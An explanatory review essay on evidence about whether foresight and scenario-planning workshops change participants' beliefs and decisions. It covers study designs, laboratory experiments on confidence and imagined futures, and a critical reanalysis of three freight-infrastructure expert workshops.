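# Do participatory foresight workshops change participants' beliefs and decisions?

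## What foresight workshops are and how a change of mind is measured

A foresight workshop is a structured meeting in which participants explore possible futures together to inform present choices. Companies hold them before committing to large investments, governments hold them while drawing up long-term plans, and towns hold them when residents want a say in how the town develops. BetterEvaluation's *Foresight evaluation*, a guide for people who assess such work, gives a typical horizon of more than five years, which is longer than most strategic plans cover.

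Many of these meetings use scenarios, which are coherent accounts of how the future could unfold. Organisers usually prepare a contrasting set and don't present any of them as a forecast. A forecast for a town's water supply might be that demand will rise 12% by 2045. Two scenarios for the same town might describe a 2045 in which the main employer has left and half the pipes serve empty streets, and another in which the population has doubled and the summers are dry. Participants work out what they would need to do in each scenario, and don't have to say which is likelier.

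Organisers often report that participants leave foresight workshops thinking differently. This may well be true, but it is hard to establish, because "thinking differently" can mean several things and the usual way of checking is to ask participants as they leave.

### The main formats

In corporate scenario planning, managers build or use several scenarios and test the company's plans and assumptions against each one. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, compared the best-known methods and found four phases in nearly all of them: managers prepare the project, study the forces acting on the business, write the scenarios and then use them. In a common version, the managers rank those forces by importance and uncertainty, then build the scenarios around the ones that score high on both. The methods differ most at the end. Some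 finish with a chosen strategy, some finish with a list of warning signs, and some have no end point because their inventors want scenario work to become a company habit.

In a Danish scenario workshop, citizens, policymakers, business representatives and experts spend about two days criticising ready-made scenarios and then writing a vision and an action plan. *Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark* (Andersen and Jæger, 2001) describes a series on ecologically sustainable housing that the Danish Board of Technology ran in four communities in 1992. Each scenario described a day in a family's life in 2010. In one, a man on his way home from work phones his kitchen to have the freezer pass a ready-made eco-meal to the microwave. Participants could keep whichever parts of the stories they liked.

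The Danish method builds on a simpler one, the futures workshop, which Robert Jungk and Norbert Müllert devised. Participants start from what is wrong with the present, imagine something much better, and then turn the vision into actions. According to Involve's *Future workshop*, a common version fits into one day, with criticism in the morning, visions after lunch and implementation in the rest of the afternoon. In *Future workshop*, von Meyer-Höfer and Elsasser (2022) use the same name for a process that usually lasts a few months and can run for years.

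In backcasting, participants choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In a tabletop exercise, they play roles and talk through their responses as a facilitator reveals events one at a time. In a deliberative panel, such as a citizens' jury or consensus conference, citizens receive balanced information and discuss an issue before giving their views. Organisers usually recruit them by lot. Andersen and Jæger contrast citizens' juries, where lay people are the core, with their own method, the Danish scenario workshop, where lay people are one of four groups.

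Foresight workshops therefore vary so much that it is hard to give a single answer to whether they work. Andersen, Hansen and Selin (2021), in *Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning*, found that projects seldom follow the same protocol, that they get little coverage in academic journals, and that sponsors often keep the results confidential. Even projects described as "participatory" may not include the public as participants. Neuhoff, Simeone and Holst Laursen (2023), in *Forms of participatory futuring for urban sustainability*, reviewed 103 papers on imagining the future of cities, and in 18 of them the participants were experts, with the public at most kept informed.

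### The claim from Shell

The best-known statement of the purpose of this work comes from Pierre Wack, who from 1971 to 1981 directed the part of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell's planning group that studied the business environment. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) says his team first tried to write scenarios that would not embarrass them when they later compared them with reality, but gave that up. "Our real target was the microcosms of our decision makers," he wrote. By a microcosm he meant what psychologists call a mental model, a person's internal picture of how a system works and what causes what. On this view, scenarios fail if they leave the managers' picture of the world unchanged, however well they are presented. Wack also claimed that managers' behaviour will not change unless the company's shared picture changes.

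Arie de Geus, who later coordinated corporate planning at Shell, put the same idea in terms of learning. In his *Stockton Lecture* at London Business School, de Geus (1990) broke a decision into four steps: managers notice a signal, fit it into their mental picture, draw conclusions and act. He thought that everyone with the power to act had to go through these steps personally, in a group, and that explaining them afterwards could not make up for missing them. A workshop is a way to take people through the early steps before the decision is urgent. De Geus said that Shell had cut the time from signal to action by a factor of three when managers explored their options separately from the decision meeting. He did not say how many decisions that figure covered.

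Both men were describing a programme they had helped to run, so theirs is a hypothesis from well-placed insiders, and it has been influential. Frith and Tapinos trace changed mental models through three decades of scenario literature as the outcome that authors most want, but they point out that the term is ambiguous. Some researchers use "mental model" for the content of a manager's thinking, such as her view of her competitors and markets. Others use it for her style of thinking, which is much easier to test. The difference matters when reading results, because a manager may rate herself as more open to new ideas after a workshop without having revised any of her beliefs about, for example, the price of oil.

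### From knowing something to doing something

Suppose a manager at a water company attends a workshop about drought. She might learn that river flows have fallen for twenty years, which is a gain in knowledge. She might raise her probability of a severe drought by 2040 from 20% to 35%, or keep it at 20% but become much less sure of it; both are changes in belief. She might come to value a new reservoir more than lower bills, which is a change in preference. She might then intend to propose a reservoir at the next board meeting, and the board might decide to build it. Years later, the reservoir may have an effect on the world by keeping the taps running.

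Any of these links can break. People often learn facts without revising what they expect. Two managers can agree on 35% and still want different things because one of them minds high bills more. Stating a preference on a form is easy, whereas making a proposal to the board takes time and puts the manager's standing at risk. Even a manager who fully intends to act usually needs colleagues who were not in the room, which is the problem that worried de Geus. The drought may also never come, or the board may have been about to build the reservoir anyway.

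A decision also isn't reliable evidence that beliefs changed. The company might build the reservoir because a regulator insisted on it, even if the workshop changed nobody's beliefs.

Confidence needs to be measured separately, because many scenario planners think managers are too sure of their picture of the future and try to make them less so. A workshop might succeed, for example, if a manager who used to put the chance of drought between 15% and 25% now says it could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. An evaluator who asks only for a single best guess could record no change.

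In 1972 Wack's team presented scenarios to Shell's second tier of management in unusually long meetings. The audience was so appreciative that the planners thought they had won over a large share of it, and a questionnaire at the end would probably have produced excellent results. Over the following months, however, the planners found that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. That fraction is Wack's own estimate, but it reflects poorly on his team's work, which makes it more believable.

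The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research on scenario planning and concluded that even well-crafted scenarios can fail to influence public policy when they lack support from key people or have no secure place in the organisation that should use them. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, reviewed 137 articles and put the outcomes in a similar order, with thinking and learning first, decisions next and company performance last. They found limited evidence at every stage, and only two studies had tested the link to performance.

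### Study designs and the errors they leave open

The weakest evidence from participants is the satisfaction form they fill in at the end. After the Danish workshops, participants told evaluators that the experience had been an important learning exercise and had paved the way for better local dialogue. They may have been right, but such a form records no earlier answer to compare with the later one. It is also highly vulnerable to the demand effect, in which participants shift their answers towards what they sense the organisers hope to hear. People tend to answer generously after two days with friendly hosts. Testimony from the hosts is weaker still. Bayer, in *Transformative learning through Robert Jungk's "Future Workshop"*, supports the case for learning with the practical experience of people who moderate such workshops and have an interest in seeing them succeed.

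In a before-and-after study, the evaluator asks the same people the same questions before and after the workshop. Their answers may change because of outside events rather than the workshop. Wack conceded that the oil embargo of October 1973 convinced any managers whom his scenarios had not, so an evaluator who surveyed them before and after that autumn would have credited the scenarios with changes of mind that the embargo caused.

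Dropout can also distort the result. If 100 people fill in the first form and only the 70 keenest fill in the second, the average can rise even if nobody changed their mind. The evaluator can avoid this by comparing the first and second answers of those 70 alone, but the result then describes only people keen enough to stay.

Random answers can also make it look as if the workshop changed someone's mind. A participant with no real opinion may tick 4 on a ten-point scale in the morning and 7 in the evening. The demand effect also remains, and may get worse, because participants who have already seen the questions can guess which answers are supposed to shift.

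A control group helps separate the workshop's effect from that of outside events. It consists of comparable people who did not take part but answer the same questions at the same times. Suppose the participants' average estimate of the probability of a severe drought rises from 30% to 42%, while the control group's rises from 30% to 38% because a dry spring was in the news. The workshop's apparent effect is then 12 points minus 8, or 4 points. A before-and-after study without a control group would have put the effect at 12 points.

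This comparison can't rule out self-selection, the difference between people who choose to attend and people who do not. Volunteers may already have been changing their minds, which could be why they volunteered. A similar problem arises when organisers choose the places. The Danish organisers picked communities that had already made some positive effort in urban ecology. That was sensible if they wanted lively workshops, but anyone who later compared those towns with their neighbours would have credited the workshops with enthusiasm that was there beforehand.

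Random assignment solves this problem by letting chance decide who attends from among everyone who is willing, so that the two groups differ at the start only by luck. It still has three weaknesses. The result applies only to people who were willing to attend. The groups can become unequal again if more people drop out of one than the other. Participants also know that they went to a workshop and can guess its purpose, so the demand effect remains. A researcher can reduce this effect by giving the control group an equally long and pleasant workshop on an unrelated subject, much as a drug trial uses a placebo. A larger, practical obstacle is that senior executives generally don't accept random assignment to a strategy retreat.

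Any of these designs can include a delayed follow-up, in which the evaluator returns weeks or months later. This shows whether a change lasted, and it probably weakens the demand effect, since the hosts are no longer present. Longer delays increase dropout and, unless the control group also answers again, make it harder to separate the workshop's effect from that of outside events. The right delay depends on the outcome. De Geus reported gaps of 18 months between the first signal and the implementation of a major change, such as closing a manufacturing site, and in some cases five years or more. A survey after three months can show that a change in belief has faded, but it is too early to measure most decisions of that size.

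Much of the research on scenario planning is near the weak end of this range. The faults Balarezo and Nielsen list include missing control groups, short gaps between surveys and reliance on self-reports, and one of the studies they cite had nine respondents. BetterEvaluation recommends baseline data, decent response rates and some estimate of what would have happened without the workshop. It also advises evaluators to steer clients towards asking what a workshop contributed rather than what it caused. That seems fair for effects on the world that may take decades to appear, but it is too cautious for beliefs, which an evaluator can measure the same afternoon, including in a control group.

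### Gross and net change

Gross and net change are both valid measures of how participants' views shifted, but they can differ widely even in a well-designed study. Gross change is the share of individual answers that moved in any direction. Net change is the change in the group average, where opposite moves cancel out. Suppose 100 people rate their support for a new reservoir on a ten-point scale before and after a workshop. If 40 move up one point, 35 move down one point, and 25 stay the same, the gross change is 75%, but the net change is only 0.05 of a point (40 minus 35, divided by 100).

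To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. The result is the effect size, d. If the standard deviation here were 2 points, d would be 0.025, a negligible effect.

So three quarters of the participants changed their minds, but the workshop had no effect on average. Which figure matters depends on the aim. A government that wants to know whether a workshop will build support for the reservoir needs the net change. Someone who only wants people to reconsider has reason to look at the gross change, and also at the spread of the answers, because opposite moves may have brought the two camps closer together.

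Random answering inflates gross change, but largely cancels out in the average. A gross figure therefore means little until the researcher has the same figure for a control group. If 75% of workshop participants gave a different answer the second time, but so did 60 out of 100 people who spent the day at their desks, the workshop can account for only about 15 of the 75 percentage points.

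## Laboratory experiments on scenarios and judgement

The early experiments on scenarios relied on students, who accept random assignment more readily than senior executives do. But students may know little about the topic and spend minutes or hours on work that takes a company days.

Few laboratory experiments have examined how scenarios affect judgement. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched the literature and found only three that tested whether scenarios influence managerial judgement, all with students. Two of the three measured confidence and reached opposite conclusions.

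### Do scenarios make people less sure?

In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students to forecast quantities related to a strategic issue they had chosen, such as profit margin or market share. Each student gave a best guess and a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. After a scenario exercise, the students answered again and gave wider ranges.

Scenario planners want this result because people's ranges are usually too narrow. Someone who is 90% sure of a range should be wrong about one time in ten, but most people are wrong much more often.

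In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave 186 psychology undergraduates one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked them for forecasts covering the next fifty years on topics including Chicago's murder rate and the world's population. Students who had read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none. Those who had read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who had read one, although in scenario planning such conflict is supposed to make people less certain.

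Phadnis and colleagues suggest that differences in control groups may explain the conflicting results. Schoemaker had no control group, so his business students may have widened their ranges simply because they were asked the same question twice, with a long discussion of the future in between, and took that as a hint to revise their answers. Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, but it read nothing, so any information about Chicago, even a page of statistics, might have raised confidence in the same way.

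Phadnis and colleagues also suggest that familiarity explains the difference between the two studies' results. A student thinking about an issue she chose herself already has a settled view, which a scenario can disturb. An undergraduate who has never thought about murder rates has no such view, and a scenario gives him something to base one on. This would be good news for scenario planners, because managers know their own industries. But Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, point out that Schoemaker's questions also covered topics such as the number of medals won at a forthcoming Olympics. MBA students are not experts on that, so familiarity may not differ enough between the two studies to explain their different results.

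It seems more likely that the studies disagree because they measured different things. Schoemaker looked at the width of a range, while Kuhn and Sniezek found a rise in how sure people felt about a forecast. Kuhn and Sniezek designed their experiment to distinguish the two, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect what they call subjective uncertainty, even though a second scenario did not lower confidence. A person's range can widen while her confidence in a forecast rises. For example, a water manager who expects demand to grow by 12% might widen her range from 5–20% to 0–30% after reading two scenarios, yet feel surer of the 12% because she now has a story that leads to it. An evaluator who asked her for a range would report that the workshop had reduced overconfidence, while one who asked how confident she felt would report the reverse.

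Later experiments give more reason to doubt the value of adding a second scenario. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports experiments in which people made forecasts from a best-case or worst-case scenario, and some of them had also seen the opposite one. Seeing the opposite scenario pushed forecasts further in the direction of the original and made people more confident in them, although logically it should have made no difference, because it described another possible world. Apparently a bad future seems worse when people compare it with a good one. Foresight workshops nearly always present contrasting scenarios, so organisers can't assume that the contrast makes participants less certain about the future.

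A wider range also doesn't prove better judgement, since a forecast that market share will fall between 0% and 100% cannot be wrong. The proper test is whether about nine in ten of the 90% ranges contain the true value. For Kuhn and Sniezek's fifty-year forecasts, this test cannot be completed before the 2040s.

Scenario researchers still make this claim despite the conflicting evidence. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, the introduction to a special issue of a management journal, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), including Schoemaker, write that a small set of scenarios can help compensate for overconfidence. The experiments offer only weak evidence that scenarios widen people's ranges, and they suggest that scenarios make people feel more sure.

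### Why an imagined future seems likelier

Older research gives a reason to worry about vivid scenarios in particular. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that those who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory did, although neither group had learned anything new about the race. In 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter extended the finding to events in people's own lives, such as being arrested. They also tested it outside the laboratory, where residents who imagined themselves enjoying cable television later subscribed more than twice as often as residents who had only heard about its advantages.

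The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who proposed this in 1973, wrote that people treat the plausibility of the scenarios they can think of as a clue to an event's likelihood (quoted in Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025, *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*).

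In a workshop, this effect could raise a manager's estimate of the chance of a severe drought from 20% to 30% after an afternoon spent in a scenario with empty taps and water tankers in the street. No one has shown her a rainfall record or a climate model, so if 20% was a fair reading of the evidence beforehand, it still is. Yet a before-and-after survey would show that the workshop had changed her mind, and the organisers would probably see that as a success.

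A balanced set of scenarios may reduce the problem if each is equally easy to picture, but disasters tend to be easier to picture than slow improvement. Even a balanced set of vivid scenarios can make all of them seem more likely and the futures left out seem less likely.

Adding detail can make a scenario seem more likely, although adding a condition can never make it more probable. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a town's main employer leaves and, if it does, a 50% chance that families follow and half the pipes serve empty streets. The whole story then has a 10% chance (0.2 × 0.5). People often judge it more likely than the departure alone because each step seems to explain the next. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

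Schoemaker thought that scenario planning might use one bias to correct another. He argued that people are too confident in a narrow range of outcomes, and that a coherent story can make an outcome outside that range believable enough for them to widen it. The idea is ingenious but somewhat uncomfortable, because the method would work by making unlikely outcomes seem likelier than they are, and the two errors may not be the same size.

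The conjunction explanation of how scenarios work may be wrong. It was never well supported, and there is now some evidence against it. Derbyshire and colleagues report that they tried to extend Schoemaker's finding in a similar experiment and failed. They add that the field studies by Phadnis and colleagues, which found no overall shift in experts' confidence, did not reproduce it either. Schoemaker objected that they had misrepresented the field studies and overlooked Kuhn and Sniezek. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science: A reply*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) stand by the words "did not replicate" but agree that Schoemaker never tested the conjunction explanation directly in 1993. He had offered it as an interpretation of his results.

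### How much depends on the wording

Scenario planners often ask participants for outcomes that are "extreme, yet still plausible", because they believe that asking about plausibility frees people from thinking about probability. In a 2025 experiment on this wording, Derbyshire and colleagues recruited 264 graduates online and showed them diagrams of the forces acting on British house prices and on deaths from Covid-19 in England. They gave everyone a current figure (for houses, a median price of £264,244) and asked for a high and a low value some months ahead. They asked some participants for "surprising" values, others for "plausible" ones and others for "probable" ones.

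The word "surprising" produced much wider ranges than "plausible" or "probable". Among people who saw the simpler house-price diagram, the average gap between the high and low values was about £174,000 for "surprising", £100,000 for "plausible" and £66,000 for "probable". Across both diagrams, the effect size for "surprising" against "probable" was 0.85 for house prices, which is large, and 0.33 for Covid deaths, where a few enormous guesses made the averages unstable. "Plausible" and "probable" differed modestly for house prices (d = 0.27) and not detectably for Covid deaths. More complicated diagrams made no difference.

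Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that scenario planners should ask for surprises. That is reasonable advice if the aim is to elicit extreme possibilities. But a person who gives a more extreme number when asked for a surprising one is following the instruction, and her beliefs may not have changed. If one word can change the range this much, a survey has to use the same wording before and after a workshop, or its results will reflect the change in wording.

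The wording of the material participants work from also matters. For her doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, Crawford (2021) wrote high-threat and low-threat versions of short descriptions of organisations, including a zoo and a confectionery company. Volunteers then worked through stages of a standard scenario method while she examined how they generated ideas, linked causes to effects and evaluated the results. She concluded that even the smallest change in the information could bias scenario thinking in several ways.

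A facilitator who opens with an alarming briefing may therefore shape the scenarios before participants start writing them. Crawford lists the lack of control conditions among the thesis's limitations. Without a group that read a neutral description, a difference in concern between readers of the two versions can't show whether the threatening one raised concern or the reassuring one lowered it.

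### From judgements to choices

Beliefs and ranges are only part of what organisers promise. A few experiments have looked at how well people decide.

In *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso (2023) gave 11 employees of a manufacturing company and 36 engineering students ten minutes to choose between two product concepts, using a report on costs and carbon emissions. Participants then rated their own decision-making by agreeing or disagreeing with 16 statements. In a second round with new concepts, 28 participants received a report that included two future scenarios for each concept, while the other 19 received the same kind of report as before.

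The researchers grouped the statements into seven good practices. The scenario group improved relative to the control group on six of them, but none of the seven differences was statistically significant. The largest relative gain was in considering uncertainty, where the scenario group's score rose by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4 and the control group's fell by 0.32. The relative gains in transparency and awareness of bias came from declines in the control group, while the scenario group held steady.

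The scenario group's advantage on six of the seven practices is weaker evidence than it seems. If scenarios had no effect and the practices varied independently, six or more would still favour the scenario group about 6% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because a person who feels good about one aspect of a decision tends to feel good about the others. The students could also talk freely within their groups, so the 22 students with scenarios were closer to a single observation than to 22 independent ones. And someone who has just received two scenarios will naturally agree that she "considered uncertainty", whether or not it changed her choice.

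In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) randomly assigned a much larger sample of 252 graduate management students to a full scenario process, a partial one or a control group. One outcome was the framing bias, in which people choose differently when the same facts are presented as a gain or as a loss. For example, a plan that keeps water running for 40,000 of a town's 60,000 homes sounds better than one that cuts off 20,000, although the plans are the same. Scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did, although the students rated that quality themselves.

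The framing result deserves more weight than participants' ratings of their own decisions, which tend to rise after any orderly and absorbing process. A framing effect is measured from what people choose, and participants can't easily fake its absence because they would have to know the other wording. The result is also compatible with Crawford's thesis. Scenario work may protect people against the wording of the decision but still leave them exposed to the wording of the briefing they used to build the scenarios.

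Recording choices that have consequences within the task is better still. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), a team including Jordan Fischbach, David Krantz and Howard Kunreuther asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several objectives and a great deal of uncertainty. Everyone explored a large set of options with a computer-style decision aid, which showed some people scenarios and others forecasts. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies, meaning ones that perform well across the whole range of uncertainties.

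This comparison is fairer than most because the control group also had a tool and a reason to think hard about the future, so the difference is hard to attribute to extra attention or effort. The difference is also relevant to the purpose of scenario planning, which is to help managers who can't predict the future make plans that would work in several possible futures.

Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, studied strategic inertia, the tendency to keep to a strategy after conditions have changed. Their subjects played a business simulation over many rounds. During the game, the strategy that had been winning stopped working, and players had to switch to another to succeed. Players who had imagined different futures for the industry in a scenario exercise were more likely to switch to the new winning strategy.

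The exercise affected players' choices indirectly. It made them more likely to believe in a new strategy, and those who believed in one were more likely to adopt it. Researchers estimate this kind of indirect effect by multiplying the exercise's effect on belief by belief's effect on adoption. The finding fits Pierre Wack's argument at Shell that managers will not act differently until their picture of the world changes. It also suggests that people may need to believe in a new strategy, as well as doubt the old one, before they switch.

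The second step is less secure than the first because a researcher can choose who does the exercise but not who is convinced by it. Sharper players may both see the merits of a new strategy and switch sooner, in which case belief and switching would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

The exercise also helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy. In an earlier experiment, described by Derbyshire and colleagues, Pino Audia, Edwin Locke and Ken Smith gave two groups the same task but told one that the organisation had performed well and the other that it had performed badly. The group told of past success was less willing to change strategy when conditions changed radically. This is a problem for foresight workshops, because companies with a long run of good results are the most likely to miss a change in their market, and scenario exercises influence their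 managers least.

Another limitation is that switching strategies was the right choice in the game. Any exercise that made players more willing to switch would therefore have seemed to improve their judgement, even though the same willingness could lead a company to abandon a sound strategy. A second version of the game, in which the old strategy kept winning, would show whether scenarios help people recognise when to change or just make them more willing to change.

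### Can a laboratory test scenario planning at all?

Some researchers think that experiments like these leave out what matters. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that organisations form their strategies in response to complex, shifting surroundings, and that a laboratory removes the features that determine how they respond. The objection seems especially apt here, since complexity is the reason for using scenarios. A student forecasting Olympic medals, for example, has no rivals or boss to consider. Many practitioners appear to agree with the objection. Derbyshire and colleagues retell Gerard Hodgkinson's account of urging scientific methods on an audience of prominent practitioners, who received the idea badly.

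Derbyshire and colleagues accept Mintzberg's point that the world is untidy, but argue that experiments can still be useful. They compare scenario planning to treating an illness that has several causes. Doctors may expect a drug and a social programme to work best together, but they still test each alone, and then test whether the combination does more than the sum of the two effects. Similarly, a researcher can test the effect of reading a scenario without claiming that reading is all that happens in a workshop. Case studies can then follow the whole process in a real organisation, which experiments do badly.

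They also argue against expecting exact repetition. A direct replication copies the original experiment, whereas a conceptual replication tests the same idea with different people or methods. They favour conceptual replication because no two workshops are alike, and they say that a real effect should appear more often than not. This standard is sensible but loose, because a supporter can always blame a failed result on the new setting. Schoemaker did this in part when he insisted on the differences between his study and later ones.

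Ahti Salo, a systems analyst at Aalto University, supports more experiments but shows how quickly they become unmanageable. In Salo (2023), *On the boundaries of experimental research on scenario planning*, he imagines a study that varies just four things, each with two settings:

- few scenarios or many
- numerical or verbal descriptions of uncertainty
- students or experienced managers
- strangers or close colleagues

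That makes 16 combinations. With five people per group, the study needs 80 participants to observe each combination once and 1,600 to observe each one 20 times. No participant can take part twice, because the first exercise would affect their responses in the second. Salo expects experiments to reveal general patterns but doubts that they will predict the outcome of a particular workshop. He also says that the value of scenarios depends on how turbulent the environment is. In a stable industry, an exercise could change every manager's mental model and still not be worth the company's time.

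Mintzberg's objection is a sound reason not to apply numerical results from students to boards of directors, but it is a much weaker defence of practitioners' claims. The claim that scenarios reduce overconfidence is about individual judgement, which can be tested in students too. If the effect appears only among experienced managers in a group, advocates can say so in advance, and researchers can test that claim instead.

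Derbyshire and colleagues would like to see an experiment run in a real company and repeated in several others, and they think a research council would fund it. They believe no study of scenario planning has yet combined random assignment with random sampling, which makes the subjects representative. Even if a company agreed to take part, its managers talk to each other, so the control group might hear about the scenarios, which isn't a problem in a laboratory.

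## Before-and-after studies of managers and planners

Phadnis and colleagues came fairly close to running an experiment inside real organisations. They tested experienced people on decisions that public agencies faced, but had no control group. Researchers at Colorado State University have surveyed a wider range of organisations, mostly with questionnaires in which participants rate themselves or their employer.

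### Three workshops on freight

The workshops were part of a project on the roads, railways and ports that the United States will need to move goods over the next 30 years. A state transport department hosted Study I, an ocean port hosted Study II and a federal transport agency hosted Study III. The experts judged 16 possible investments in Study I, 15 in Study II and 13 types of infrastructure in Study III.

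The organisers invited the experts for their knowledge of the region rather than asking for volunteers. The experts included owners of haulage firms, transport executives at large companies and government planners. At the start of the day, the head of the host agency told them that it would consider their views in its planning. According to *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016), the hosts did intend to use the results, so the experts had more reason to take the questions seriously than students usually do.

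Two to five days before the workshop, each expert stated in an online form whether the agency should go ahead with each investment in Studies I and II, and how sure they were of each answer. The researchers then sent each expert a brochure describing one scenario, chosen at random within each type of employer so that every scenario had a similar mix of hauliers, planners and so on.

On the morning of the workshop, experts with the same scenario met in their own room, watched a video about it and discussed what the region would need. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed one to three as wasteful, placing poker chips on a shared sheet. After discussing the result, they could change their votes. Then they filled in the original form again.

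After lunch, everyone watched the videos for all the scenarios and heard how the other rooms had voted. They discussed which investments would be useful in most of the scenarios and which only in some, then filled in the form one last time. The forms were anonymous, which should have reduced the demand effect.

### Changed answers, unchanged average

In Study I, Phadnis and colleagues could compare 343 recommendations before the workshop and at the end of the day. Experts had changed the recommendation, their confidence in it or both in 189 cases (55.1%), and in Study II they did so in 198 of 285 (69.5%). Yet average confidence in Study II rose only from 0.811 to 0.814, on a scale where 1 is certainty and 0.5 is a coin toss. In Study I, experts were "highly certain" of 46% of their recommendations both before and after.

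Study II's form had seven levels of confidence and Study I's had four, so a small shift was more likely to move an expert to a different level in Study II. The higher figure in Study II therefore doesn't show that its workshop was more persuasive.

Some of the changes in both studies must be due to random answering, but it is hard to say how many without a control group. Based on the published counts, randomly shuffling all the final answers in Study I among the experts and investments would make about 76% of them differ from the first answers, which gives a rough upper benchmark. The actual figure was 55%, low enough to suggest that the experts were not answering entirely at random, but too high to ignore noise.

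Phadnis and colleagues say they could not have a control group because the workshops were meant to collect the experts' views for the agency. It would have been easier to send everyone the first form twice, a few days apart, before they saw any scenario. The share of answers that changed between the two forms would have given an estimate of the noise without excluding anyone from the workshops.

Average confidence may have stayed flat because individual changes were random, or because real changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Some student experiments had suggested that scenarios lower confidence and others that they raise it, but this result is evidence against either being a general effect among experts. It cannot show whether the experts were overconfident to begin with, because no later event can prove a recommendation to build a railway 81% right.

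The recommendations themselves did shift in Study I. Experts supported the investment in 274 of the 343 cases (80%) before the workshop and 249 (73%) afterwards. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.025, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in forty if nothing had changed. The evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests, because each expert contributed up to 16 of the answers. Still, there is at least a hint that a day spent considering contrasting futures made the experts somewhat more reluctant to build.

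### The pull of a single scenario

If the changes were only noise, they should have been unrelated to the scenario each expert received. Phadnis and colleagues tested this by comparing the forms from before the workshop with those from just before lunch, when each expert had worked with only one scenario.

The researchers used the poker-chip votes to classify the investments. An investment counted as useful in a scenario if participants in that scenario's room gave it at least an average share of their points, and if its share of the points was at least three times its share of the vetoes. It counted as wasteful if it met the same test with points and vetoes swapped. A judgement counted as more favourable if the expert switched from no to yes, grew surer of a yes or grew less sure of a no.

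In Study II, experts changed 288 of 404 judgements over the morning. Of the changed judgements, 47.2% became more favourable to the investment and 52.8% became less favourable. When the expert's group found the investment useful, 39 of 62 changed judgements (62.9%) became more favourable. When the group found it wasteful, 48 of 70 (68.6%) became less favourable. Study I gave similar results.

Phadnis and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for both comparisons, which seem too low. A binomial test on the published counts gives about 0.01 for the useful investments and 0.006 for the wasteful ones. A more direct comparison still supports the finding. Among judgements that changed, 63% of those about useful investments became more favourable, compared with only 31% of those about wasteful ones (p-value about 0.0003).

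All of these tests treat each judgement as a separate piece of evidence, although people in the same room hear the same arguments. If a persuasive port manager talks seven colleagues out of a rail line, the test counts seven independent changes of mind, even though one person's argument caused them all. If answers within a group of seven have a correlation of 0.2, the 132 judgements carry about as much information as 60 independent ones (132 / (1 + 6 × 0.2)), and the p-value rises from 0.0003 to about 0.015. The true correlation could be higher or lower.

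A more serious problem is that the experts whose judgements changed also decided which investments were useful. Someone who has just vetoed a rail line in front of colleagues is likely to rate it lower on the next form, whatever the scenario. Part of the result is therefore just the same people giving consistent answers on the same morning.

Because participants were randomly assigned to rooms, researchers could get around this by comparing the rooms' pre-lunch answers about a single investment. A consistent difference would have to come from the scenario or from the discussion of it. To separate those two causes, researchers would need several rooms working on the same scenario.

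The experts' answers are also hard to interpret. The form asked whether the agency should make the investment over the next 30 years, but the experts had spent the whole morning considering one future, and some may have answered as if it were certain. An expert who had considered a future with little overseas trade could call a port expansion a waste of money without believing that this future would happen.

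Phadnis and colleagues suggest that a scenario gives experts new reasons for or against something they already know well. For example, after a morning spent on a scenario in which fuel is expensive, a planner may realise that a port she knows is the only one with a good rail connection. It would be reasonable for her to think a little better of the port after learning this, but less reasonable if she did so only because she had heard about one future and none of the others.

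Organisers often save time by assigning different scenarios to different groups of participants. A survey taken before participants have worked through the other scenarios could find large changes of mind that depend mostly on which one they were assigned. Surveying them after they have worked through the whole set is safer, although the scenario they know best may still influence them more than the others.

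### Confident experts and flexible plans

Experts changed their most confident judgements much less often than their judgements overall. In Study I, they changed 36.3% of the judgements they had been "highly certain" about and 55.8% of all judgements over the morning. In Study II, they changed 36.5% of the judgements they had called certain and 71.3% of all judgements.

This is a concern for scenario planners, since the managers they most want to reach are often sure of themselves. But the scale explains part of the result, because an expert who is already certain that the agency should build a road cannot become more certain, whereas one in the middle can move either way. Phadnis and colleagues point this out, and also suggest that people may dismiss a scenario that conflicts with a firmly held view. The experts may also have had good evidence for their firm judgements, and so been right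 to keep them.

In Study III, 27 experts chose how much flexibility a plan should leave for later. For each type of infrastructure, such as border crossings or highway corridors, they had four options, ranging from carrying out specific projects (the least flexible) to allocating money to that type of infrastructure (the most flexible). The least flexible option fell from 65.2% of choices before the workshop to 50.1% at the end, while the next-to-most flexible option rose from 12.3% to 23.1%.

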